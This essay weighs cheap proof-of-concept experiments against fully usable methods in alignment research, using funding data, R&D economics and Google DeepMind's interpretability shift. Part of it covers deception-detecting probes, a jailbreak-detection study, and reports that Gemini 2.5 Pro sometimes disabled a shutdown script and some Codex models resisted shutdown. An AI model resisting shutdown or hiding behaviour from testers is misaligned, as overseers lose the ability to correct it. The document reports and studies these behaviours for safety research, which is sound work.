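# Cheap Demonstrations or Usable Methods: How to Divide Alignment Research Effort

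## What the choice is and who faces it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes in it work on how to keep these systems under human control, and warns that methods that work for today's models may not work for future ones. Funders and researchers have to divide limited money, staff and computing power (compute) between two kinds of work. A demonstration, or minimal proof of concept, is the smallest and cheapest experiment that shows an idea can work at all or that a problem is real. It doesn't have to show that the idea is affordable or practical. A usable method is a safety technique reliable and cheap enough for a company to apply to a model it trains or releases.

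Dividing the effort is hard because nobody knows which approaches will still work on much stronger AI systems, or when a method will come too late for the systems it was meant for. Most of those systems will probably come from frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the largest as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI.

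### One idea at four stages

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference between the two kinds of work. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model's internal activity looks different when the model conceals something from its user. If so, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads this activity, could raise an alarm.

The easiest test uses a toy model. In a few weeks, the researcher trains a tiny network to play a bluffing card game, fits the probe to it, and catches 95% of the bluffs. The experiment can show only that the effect exists somewhere, in this case in a model that poses no danger.

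Next the researcher takes a current large model that anyone can download and instructs it to hide a product's defects in sales conversations. The probe now catches 80% of cases, and fewer in languages missing from its training data. Concealment on instruction is a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models where success should track progress on a problem in future ones. Here, the future problem is models concealing things without being told to. The 80% result doesn't show whether success on the proxy task tracks progress on that problem.

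Then a lab builds a costed prototype and runs it on ten million real conversations, about a day's traffic. The probe flags one innocent conversation in a thousand, which means roughly 10,000 false alarms a day, far more than the lab's reviewers can read. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms to 100 a day but also lowers the detection rate to 50%. The probe also adds 2% to the cost of running the model. This extra compute, together with any delay or lost usefulness, is the method's safety overhead, which many researchers call the alignment tax. Real overheads can be much higher. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI says its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it).

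Finally, in routine use, the lab runs the probe on every model it releases, refits the probe after each training run, keeps staff on call, and has a rule for what to do when an alarm is correct.

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* sets out a standard engineering scale for stages like these. It has nine levels, each with a written test that a technology must pass before it moves up. The probe's four stages fit on the scale roughly as follows.

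| Stage of the probe | Total spent so far (invented) | Nearest NASA level for software |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model | $10,000 | 3: limited software that checks the critical properties |
| Current large model | $60,000 | 4: key components working together in the laboratory |
| Costed prototype | $2 million | 6: prototype tried on full-scale, realistic problems |
| Routine use | $20 million | 9: successful operation in an actual mission |

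Nearly all of the $20 million is the cost of turning a demonstration into a usable method. In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted NASA's scale of technology readiness to AI. At the low levels, they accept hacky code and discourage testing it fully. Projects tend to get stuck around the middle, where a research team has to hand its work to product engineers and managers struggle to find resources for the next steps. People in the trade call this gap "the valley of death". Lavin and colleagues also expect some projects to return to lower levels for more research. They grade a whole system by its least mature part, so an excellent probe with nobody to respond to its alarms would get a low grade.

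An idea can succeed in a demonstration and still fail in real use. The false positive rate is the percentage of ideas that would fail in real use whose demonstrations succeed. Suppose 110 ideas go through the card-game test, and 10 of them would work in practice. If those 10 pass, along with 30 of the other 100, the false positive rate is 30%. A funder who develops every idea that passes would pay for 40 projects to get 10 working methods.

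Readiness levels leave out conditions that matter for AI. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper on military systems, adds five conditions before a system counts as ready, including goals that match the commander's intent and confidence that rests on rigorous testing. The case studies that *RAIL* (2026) summarises show why such additions are useful, since commercially mature products at level 9 score as low as 1 on a scale built for AI-specific risks. Safety methods have a further problem because the models they are used on keep changing. A spacecraft part that has reached level 9 will operate in much the same vacuum on its next flight, whereas a probe has to work on a different model at every release.

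### Showing a solution and showing a problem

The probe demonstrates a solution. Researchers also build demonstrations of problems, often with a model organism, which is a model they train to misbehave in a particular way so that they can study the misbehaviour. The two kinds of demonstration have different benefits, though funders tend to call both "proof of concept".

A demonstrated solution is worth little until somebody develops it into a usable method, and does so before the deadline. A demonstrated problem can be useful the week it comes out, if a lab delays a release because of it or a funder opens a new programme. It also gives researchers something to test solutions on. But its value depends on persuading people, and the fifth demonstration of the same danger will probably change fewer minds than the first, while a fifth candidate solution is another chance of success. The two kinds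 of demonstration can also mislead in different ways. A solution may work only in a toy setting, while a problem may appear only because the researchers trained it into the model. Failing to produce a problem in today's models is also weak evidence that stronger ones will be free of it.

Either kind of safety research can also make AI systems more capable, an effect called capability spillover. For example, a lab that can detect when its model is withholding information could use the same signal to get better answers from it.

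### Who decides, and with how much money

Philanthropic funders face the most visible choice, and their budgets have roughly tripled in a year. The figures below come from the 1 November version of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by a small grantmaking platform. Many are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The figures cover policy work and training as well as alignment research.

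| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m |
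| Sum | about $570m | about $1,850m |

More than half of the expected total comes from Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation's funding for technical AI safety, security and field-building was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving and intended to scale up rigorous alignment research. Manifund, by contrast, describes a round in which 33 projects shared $1 million, or about $30,000 each, so the Resolution grant would pay for more than 5,000 projects of that size.

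Funders can also use staged funding, which means paying for a project in steps and deciding after each step whether to continue, change or stop. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new safety organisations, starts at $200,000 to $2 million and can rise to $200 million or more. Coefficient Giving tells founders that they might ask for the second step within three months if they have tested a few ideas and one has caught on.

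Government programmes are smaller. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million in funding, some of it from companies and charities, and has made its first 60 grants. Making 60 grants at once is an example of parallel paths, which means funding several approaches to one problem because it is unclear which will work. In the United States, two federal research agencies run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control.

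Labs divide up staff and compute more than cash. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that splits its compute among making models more capable, safety research, and serving customers, so any extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. Few figures on the actual split are public. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week at one company is thin evidence, but it measures actual use, and promises have proved a poor guide to that. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had then secured to its Superalignment team, but sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never got close to that amount and that managers routinely turned down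 its requests for more.

Individual researchers also face this choice, mostly in how they spend their own time. A toy experiment takes one person a few weeks, and funding for it has become quick to get. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants, decides on sums of up to $20,000 in five days on average, according to Manifund. Developing a usable method usually requires a job at a lab, or at least a lab's cooperation.

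All of these budgets may soon look small. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) traces three ways money from the listing could reach charity. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, and company matches would add about $53 billion at a share price of $95. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the pledge is not legally binding. Most of this money is not available yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the founders may have to wait until November 2027, and the fund has no announced timetable.

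Nobody knows how much of it will reach alignment research. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) found charities from global health to animal welfare preparing for a share. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI also lists, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Five per cent of that would be $2 billion, more than all the funders in the table together expect to give in 2026.

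People who can judge proposals may be the scarcer resource. Muehlhauser, who works at Coefficient Giving, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker there would probably move over $30 million in the first year. Moving that much in grants of $30,000 would take over a thousand decisions, or about four every working day. So a shortage of grantmakers pushes money towards large projects, whatever the merits of small ones.

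### Three views, and what divides them

All sides argue in terms of expected value, which is the average payoff with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A $1 million project with a one-in-fifty chance of a result worth $100 million has an expected value of $2 million, so it is worth funding even though it will most likely fail. They disagree about the probabilities and about how much a late success is worth.

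One view favours many cheap demonstrations. Each is a real option, meaning that it gives the funder the right, but not the obligation, to make a larger investment later. A funder who holds many such options can wait to see which ideas do well before spending large sums.

Others want to aim at usable methods from the start. They think most of the difficulty lies in problems that a demonstration leaves out, like the 10,000 false alarms, and that researchers can find these problems only by working on real systems. They would accept trying fewer ideas in order to do that work.

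A third group would do slow foundational work first. They think nobody understands trained models well enough yet to know what is worth demonstrating or building. When OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, it accepted a mild form of this argument, namely that outsiders should do foundational and conceptual work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop scaling.

The groups disagree on several questions of fact, and there is evidence on each. The first is whether demonstrations become methods or mostly sit unused because nobody funds their development. If most sit unused, funding more of them adds little. Another is whether results on today's models predict how stronger ones behave. If they don't, a prototype on a current model may be no better a guide than the card game, and the case for theory is stronger. A further question is whether funders stop failing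 projects, as the options argument assumes. How much time is left matters to everyone, but most to the third group, whose work takes longest. The last question is which institutions are suited to which work. Unlike a university, a lab can try a probe on ten million real conversations, but a university can let someone spend five years on a theory with no product in sight.

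## The case for many cheap demonstrations

Supporters of cheap demonstrations would rather fund many of them than build a few ideas at great expense, because nobody can tell in advance which alignment ideas will work. The funder loses only the small cost of a demonstration if it fails, and can develop the idea further if it succeeds, for a gain that may be hundreds of times that cost. Economists worked out most of the theory behind this view between the 1950s and the 1990s, with fighter aircraft, oil wells and power stations in mind.

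### A demonstration as an option

The economist Stewart Myers coined the term "real option" in 1977, by analogy with stock options. An investor pays a small premium today for the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, until an expiry date. If the share is worth less than the exercise price, the investor lets the option lapse and loses only the premium. In alignment research, the premium corresponds to the effort spent on a demonstration, the exercise price to the effort needed to develop it into a usable method, and the expiry date to the deadline after which a method comes too late.

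Like any option, a demonstration is worth more when the outcome is more uncertain. Suppose an idea costs 20 units to develop. A safe idea will turn out to be worth either 15 or 25, with equal odds, and a wild idea either 0 or 40. Both are worth 20 on average, so a funder who develops either one without knowing its value gains nothing on average. A funder who can learn the value first will develop the idea only if it is worth more than 20. Half the time, that yields a gain of 5 from the safe idea or 20 from the wild one, which averages out to 2.5 and 10. It is therefore worth paying up to 2.5 to demonstrate the safe idea and up to 10 to demonstrate the wild one.

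Supporters treat the field's ignorance as a reason to test widely. But uncertainty justifies testing only to the extent that a demonstration can reduce it before the big spending starts. If good and bad ideas look the same in a demonstration, the option to see the result before spending more is worth nothing.

### A budget of 40 units

An example shows how large the advantage can be and when it disappears. A funder has 40 units of money. A demonstration costs 1 unit, and developing an approach costs 20. Each approach has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others.

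The funder could spend everything on developing two untested approaches. Each has a 90% chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the chance of getting at least one working method is 19%.

Alternatively, the funder could pay for 20 demonstrations and keep 20 units to develop one approach that passes. Suppose first that the demonstrations are perfect, so that an approach passes if and only if it would work. The plan then fails only when none of the 20 approaches would work, which happens 0.9^20 = 12% of the time, so the chance of success is 88%. Two perfect demonstrations and one development would match the 19% for only 22 units.

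Real demonstrations are sometimes wrong. Suppose 80% of good ideas pass, but so do 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 ideas, 10 are good and 90 are bad, so 8 good ideas and 18 bad ones pass. About 31% of the ideas that pass would therefore work. With 20 demonstrations, at least one idea is almost certain to pass, so the funder's overall chance of success is also about 31%. That is far below 88% but still well above 19%.

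If the false positive rate is f and demonstrations still catch 80% of good ideas, the chance that an idea that passes will work is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.9f). This falls to 19% when f is about 38%. Above that rate, the funder would do better to skip the demonstrations and develop two ideas chosen at random. So for demonstrations to be worth running, a good idea has to be at least a little more than twice as likely to pass as a bad one.

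| How the funder spends 40 units | Chance of a working method |
|---|---|
| Develop two untested approaches | 19% |
| 20 perfect demonstrations, then one development | 88% |
| The same, catching 80% of good ideas, with 20% false positives | 31% |
| The same, with 38% false positives | 19% |

A careful funder could improve on the 31% by testing ideas one at a time, retesting each one that passes, and developing the first that passes twice, instead of testing 20 ideas once each. An idea that passes twice has a 64% chance of working. The overall chance of success is about 52%, because the 20 units sometimes run out before any idea passes twice. This assumes that the second test doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first, so it should use a different model or setting.

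The advantage also depends on cost. If a demonstration cost 10 units instead of 1, the funder could afford only two, and even perfect ones would bring no advantage. In practice, the gap between the cost of a demonstration and the cost of a usable method is often much wider. The invented figures for the lie-detecting probe were $10,000 for a toy test and $20 million for routine use, a ratio of 1 to 2,000. At that ratio, a funder can afford much better tests than the toy version.

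The example has no deadline, and it assumes that the approaches fail independently. Both assumptions favour demonstrations.

### How many to try at once

Testing ideas one at a time costs less than testing them in parallel, because the funder can stop at the first success, but it takes longer. The US Air Force faced this choice with aircraft in the 1950s. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, advised it to run parallel projects in the early, cheap stages of a programme. The advice applied most clearly when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, it was very unsure which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. Supporters of cheap demonstrations think alignment meets all three conditions.

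Two years later, Nelson published a numerical example, which Scherer (2011) goes through in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. A fighter prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that it reveals a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. Building two prototypes at once raises the chance of at least one good design to 64%. On average, this shortens the project and saves more on development than the second prototype costs. If each month of delay does $1 million worth of harm, building three is best.

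Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building one prototype, dropping it if the design is poor, and then building another. This is even cheaper, but slower.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Funders can also mix the two plans by paying for one batch of tests, then paying for another only if the first fails. Scherer calculated the most profitable number of tests when each has a 1% chance of success. With a single round, the best plan was 108 tests, which gave a 66% chance of at least one success. With two rounds, the best plan allowed up to 174 tests and raised that chance to 83%, while the average time rose from 1 year to 1.4 years. Adding a second round increased profits substantially,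 but a third or fourth changed them little. An alignment funder could therefore get most of the benefit of splitting demonstrations into batches by using two.

The best number of tests also rises with the value of a success and with the difficulty of finding one. Payoffs in ordinary innovation are very uneven. In the samples that Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth of innovations brought in between 48% and 93% of all the profits, so missing one big success can mean losing much of the total gain. Experts' early rankings can also be a poor guide to which approach will succeed. In 1942, American officials backed five ways of making material for an atomic bomb, at an expected $100 million each. The rankings of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943, and officials cancelled the centrifuge plant, which had been one of the favourites.

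### Which to try first

When ideas differ, the funder also has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a searcher facing a row of closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown payoff x, and it costs c to open it and find out. The searcher can stop at any time and keep the best payoff found so far. Weitzman gives every box a reservation value z, which is the solution of

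c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average improvement from opening the box for someone who already has a payoff of z. So z is the existing payoff at which opening the box is only just worth its cost. The searcher should keep opening the closed box with the highest z until the best payoff found is higher than the z of every box still closed.

The resulting order can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a company is looking for a cheaper way to make a product and can use only one new process. It should research the omega process first, even though the alpha process costs less to research, saves more on average and always saves something. Research on alpha costs 15 and would reveal savings of either 100 or 55, with equal odds. Research on omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of revealing savings of 240, and otherwise would reveal none.

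Without interest, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z) for alpha, so z is 70, and 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z) for omega, so z is 140. If the company starts with alpha, it will want to look at omega afterwards whatever it finds, so it always pays for both. If it starts with omega, it has a 20% chance of finding the 240, in which case it doesn't need to spend 15 on alpha. Starting with omega is therefore worth 78 on average, against 75 for alpha. Weitzman's own version includes interest and a longer wait for omega, which make the difference smaller, but starting with omega is still better. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) also explains the result by how much the searcher learns about what to do next.

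How much an idea yields when it fails does not affect its place in the order. If omega's failures saved 50 instead of nothing, its z would still be 140. An idea is worth looking at early because it might be good enough to end the search, and Weitzman concludes that long shots with high payoffs should be among the first examined. For a funder of demonstrations, a strange idea with a small chance of solving most of the problem can therefore deserve a test before a solid idea that would help a little.

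The same formula gives the value of demonstrations to a funder with far more than 40 units and plenty of ideas. Without testing, the funder spends 200 units on average per working method, because nine out of ten developments fail. With perfect demonstrations it spends 30, on ten tests and one development. With the example's imperfect demonstrations it spends about 78, and testing stops being worthwhile only when the false positive rate reaches about 74%. A funder with only 40 units needs much more reliable demonstrations, with a break-even rate of 38%, because it has to give up one of its two developments to pay for any testing.

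Weitzman acknowledges that the rule assumes the searcher opens one box at a time, pays for each in full, and learns nothing about the others from opening one. A fixed end date would shift the best order towards less risky options. Weitzman suspects that if the payoffs are related, the searcher should favour boxes that reveal a lot about the rest, but finds no simple rule for this.

### When to keep paying

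Development can also go in steps, with a chance to stop after each. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, compare this to running a seismic test before drilling for oil. The test doesn't change how much oil there is. But even if the well looks like a losing investment on average, an oil company should pay for the test if it is cheap and informative enough, and then drill only if the result is good.

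They also work out when to continue a project that pays off only at the end. Let C be the expected cost of finishing it, μ the expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. If the funder had to decide once and for all, the rule would be to go ahead when μ is larger than C. A funder who can stop later should be more willing to continue. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the benefit follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that σ shrinks in step with the remaining cost. The funder should then continue as long as

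C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of Y in the cases where it is at least μ.

If C and σ are both 20, for instance, the funder should continue as long as the expected benefit is above about 6, rather than 20. When σ is more than about 1.25 times C, it can be right to continue even if the expected benefit is negative, because the next stage may bring very good news and the funder can quit if it doesn't. Both results depend on the funder actually quitting in that case.

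Pindyck (1992) points out in *Investments of Uncertain Cost* that some uncertainty goes away only when somebody does the work. Suppose a project needs $1 now, after which there is a 50% chance that it is finished and a 50% chance that it needs another $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. Its average cost is $3, so a company that committed to finishing it would lose $0.20 on average. But if the company can spend the first dollar and quit if the project needs the other four, its average profit is −1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = $0.40. It should start now, because it can't find out whether the project needs the extra $4 by waiting.

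Other uncertainty goes away by itself. Suppose a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal odds. Investing today earns $0.20. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, earns 0.5 × $1.20 = $0.60 on average.

Alignment research involves both kinds of uncertainty. Researchers can learn whether a probe detects concealment only by trying it, but they will learn what the next generation of models looks like, and what computing power costs by then, whether or not anyone funds research. Pindyck's distinction therefore supports running demonstrations now and putting off expensive development until it is clearer which models the methods have to work on, provided that leaves enough time to finish.

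### How alignment researchers argue for it

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine-learning researcher Steinhardt (2018) applies similar reasoning to a single project in which every part has to work, and recommends starting with the part that gives the most information per hour. Most people are tempted to do the easy parts first. Steinhardt used to do this, and often had to abandon the whole plan after reaching the hard part.

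Suppose one part of a project takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while another takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. Starting with the long part gives a 10% chance of saving 2 hours, or 0.2 hours on average. Starting with the short part gives a 35% chance of saving 12 hours, or 4.2 hours on average. When a project has many parts, Steinhardt ranks the parts by ln(1/p)/T, where p is a part's chance of success and T is the time it takes. This is roughly the rate at which failures turn up.

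Steinhardt's next step, which he calls de-risking, is to test every part quickly before finishing any of them. The hard part of building the probe was avoiding false alarms, which the bluffing card game didn't test. But a researcher could run an early version on 10,000 harmless conversations in an afternoon. If it raised about ten false alarms, that would be enough to predict 10,000 a day on a lab's full traffic. So Steinhardt's argument supports quick tests of whatever is most likely to fail, but it gives little support to toy models that leave that part out.

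Steinhardt also prefers tests that can rule out a whole approach. A project with three steps and ten ways of doing each has 1,000 versions, and the failure of one is little evidence about whether the other 999 would work. He says he made little progress for over a year before working this way, and then finished a project every four months on average. This is one person's experience, and he says other changes helped too.

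Another version of the argument comes from computer security, where "POC or GTFO" means roughly that anyone who claims to have found a flaw should show a working attack (a proof of concept) or go away. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the same attitude in alignment. It argues that people who only talk about attacks often imagine ones that would fail on some small technical detail, and then design defences against them.

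The post describes an imaginary party guest who warns the programmer of a 1980s network service about a vague danger. They agree on a defence, but the attack it guards against turns out to be normally impossible. In a second version, the programmer insists on a working example. The guest spends eight weeks building one and discovers that the original idea was wrong and the real danger is worse. They then find a defence against it. Attackers later get round that defence too, but the next discussion can start from something real.

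This is mainly an argument for demonstrating problems. Demonstrations help with solutions only by giving researchers something definite to solve. One commenter thought that only AI companies' staff had models capable enough for the tests that matter. The author replied that researchers could show many of the feared failures with public models and standard tools. Another commenter, whose team had published examples of models learning the wrong goal, called most such examples weak proofs of concept because, for instance, more varied training data would have fixed them but may not fix a model that deceives its developers on purpose.

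Other supporters ask for bets that are as uncorrelated as possible, meaning that one bet's failure has little bearing on the others' chances. Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, written in 2022 when the company was a new alignment start-up, reviews seven research programmes, finds none good enough on its own, and calls for more work on all of them. It argues that each line of research uncovers a different kind of evidence and that continued work on any single line brings diminishing returns. Most of the seven are theoretical, so the argument supports slow foundational work as much as quick experiments.

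Conjecture relies on a history in which many ideas that looked like rubbish ended up solving some important problem. One commenter objected that alignment researchers need to solve one particular problem. That seems right, so the case has to rest on the odds for alignment itself, as in the 40-unit example. Another commenter worried that people who aim for variety will produce wacky ideas and neglect careful thinking.

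Theory supports the demand for uncorrelated bets. Scherer warns that parallel tests are worth less when a single organisation picks them all and favours certain technical approaches. Twenty variations on one probe are closer to one bet than to twenty. This is a concern for alignment research, which expects to get more than half of its philanthropic money from one foundation, and it gives that foundation a reason to let other people choose some of the projects.

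### Whether demonstrations are just easy to publish

Sceptics may say that researchers like small demonstrations because they lead to quick papers, so their popularity is no evidence of their value. This incentive exists and can do harm. Suppose a researcher tries five versions of a demonstration and publishes if any of them works. If each version has a 20% false positive rate and the errors are independent, a bad idea has a 67% chance of passing at least once. Almost all good ideas also pass, but only 14% of the ideas with a published success would work in real use. A funder who spent 20 units developing one of them would do worse than one who developed two untested ideas.

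The fault here is selective reporting, which supporters can argue is easier to correct in cheap experiments than in expensive ones. A funder can ask researchers to decide in advance what counts as success and to report every attempt. Other groups can also repeat a $10,000 experiment, which hardly anyone can do with a $20 million one. And the funder is paying to find out whether an idea deserves development, so a clear failure is worth having even if no journal would publish it. Steinhardt opposes publishing most negative results because one failed attempt is such weak evidence about an approach. But he thinks a failure is useful when the researcher can explain what caused it, and that researchers can already publish such failures.

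There is also some evidence that exploring is productive. *Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific labs divide their resources, used simulations to estimate that the labs would have produced substantially less work and received substantially fewer citations if they had not explored. This finding is of limited use in answering the objection, though, because publications and citations are the measures that the sceptics distrust.

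## The case for aiming at usable methods from the start

People who want to aim at usable methods from the start distrust publication counts and many of the scores researchers set for themselves. A team can improve its score for a year without getting closer to anything a lab could use, and it may not notice because the score keeps improving. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues apply this concern to interpretability, the study of how models work inside. They think the field needs better standards more than new methods, and they would judge each result by the practical decisions it makes possible.

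Supporters also expect much of the difficulty to appear late, as the false alarms did with the imaginary probe, and a method that is still unfinished when a lab needs it offers no protection. They can accept that a low-effort test is worth running, as long as it resembles real use.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. One hope was that someone could eventually understand a model's workings well enough to rule out hidden deception. In December 2025 the team, led by Neel Nanda, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given up that aim. Its own progress and other people's had been disappointing. Models had also become more interesting to study, because they now did things that researchers had predicted for years but had barely seen before 2025,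 such as recognising when they were being tested.

The team's projects now usually start from what it calls a North Star, a goal that would help things go well with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work). One such goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. The team then picks a proxy task, such as finding a current model that behaves differently in tests and suppressing the difference. A proxy is good if success at it would convince the team that it had moved towards the North Star.

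Proxies can mislead researchers. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore keeps looking for ways a method could succeed at the proxy task without achieving the goal. If the available proxies are very poor, the team usually prefers to wait for more capable models.

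The team solves a proxy task to check that an idea is true and useful, so a project can succeed and still be a long way from a usable method. The team differs from supporters of many cheap demonstrations in where it wants to run these checks. It doesn't regard toy models, tiny language models or even model organisms as good places to explore, because a finding there may be a quirk of an artificial setup. It accepts that such projects can be great, but wants a more convincing link between them and a real goal.

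The team also tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, and fitting a probe, and builds something new only when they fail. In one project, researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would shut down before it had finished a set of maths problems, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation, but after reading the model's reasoning, the team suspected that Gemini was just confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models still occasionally resist, so the explanation may not hold for every model. The team also warns that "if your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." Simple methods are easier to deploy because every extra component adds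 settings, code and places for bugs.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, but then they have to look for an objective task on which the new insight helps. If they don't find one, they should drop the direction or extend the period once.

Whether this rule helps depends on how often good directions show early promise. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a researcher has 50 weeks, one direction in ten is good, and a good one takes ten weeks to succeed. Spending ten weeks on each of five directions gives a 41% chance of at least one success. Now suppose the researcher drops every direction that shows nothing after two weeks, and that bad directions never look promising. That leaves time to try 21 directions and finish one. If 60% of good directions show something within two weeks, the chance of success rises to 73%. If only 20% do, it falls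 to 35%. In this example, the rule raises the chance of success only if about a quarter or more of good directions show early promise. Google DeepMind allows longer periods for slow work such as designing new model architectures, but thinks that many researchers persist too long.

The team states the beliefs behind its argument. It cares mainly about AGI going well, and would worry less about North Stars if it wanted scientific understanding for its own sake. It also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, partly because it gives substantial weight to AGI arriving in two to five years. But it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps that researchers can check. Finally, it assumes that the first dangerous systems will look roughly like today's language models. Someone who rejects that assumption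 would have less reason to do almost any experimental safety work.

### The sparse autoencoder work

The team's main evidence that research without a practical test can fool the people doing it is its experience in 2024, when it spent much of the year on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people can recognise, which would make the model much easier to understand.

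The team judged an autoencoder by how closely its combination of features reproduced the original activity, given how many features it used, and they found designs that improved this score. But in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda says he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024. A perfect score would have been wonderful, but nobody expected one, and nobody knew what a slightly better imperfect score was good for. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that a better score can mean very little. Researchers tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

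Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then asked what autoencoders could do that simpler tools couldn't. They chose the task of spotting users who want help with something harmful, including users who disguise the request with a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals). They expected autoencoders to have an advantage, reasoning that a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should respond to the harmful intent itself and ignore accidental patterns in the training examples.

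They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for a harder test with different jailbreaks. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals. They compared the results with those of an ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in one layer of the model.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the harder test. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the harder test. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activity, which suggests that the autoencoder loses information about harmful intent.

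Autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting details, such as ending in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes, because the probes might otherwise have relied on them.

Smith and colleagues didn't think this result alone justified a change of direction, but there were similar results on other tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match autoencoders even where autoencoders had first looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly misled by encouraging results that vanished when they tried hard to find a strong simple method to compare against. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both projects, so this confirmation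 isn't fully independent. Still, if autoencoders were the breakthrough that people had hoped for, it shouldn't have been so hard to find tasks on which they outperformed simple methods.

The team cut back its research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool. Nanda now thinks they are good for discovering things that nobody knew to look for, but work less well than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. One such discovery was that models have internal signals for whether they recognise a person or thing. Changing these signals could make a model invent facts, or say it didn't know the answer to an easy question.

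This is good evidence for using practical tests and strong competitors. It is weaker evidence against cheap experiments, because the decisive experiment was fairly cheap. It needed fewer than 9,000 prompts and a publicly downloadable model with 9 billion parameters. The team could have saved months by running such a test earlier.

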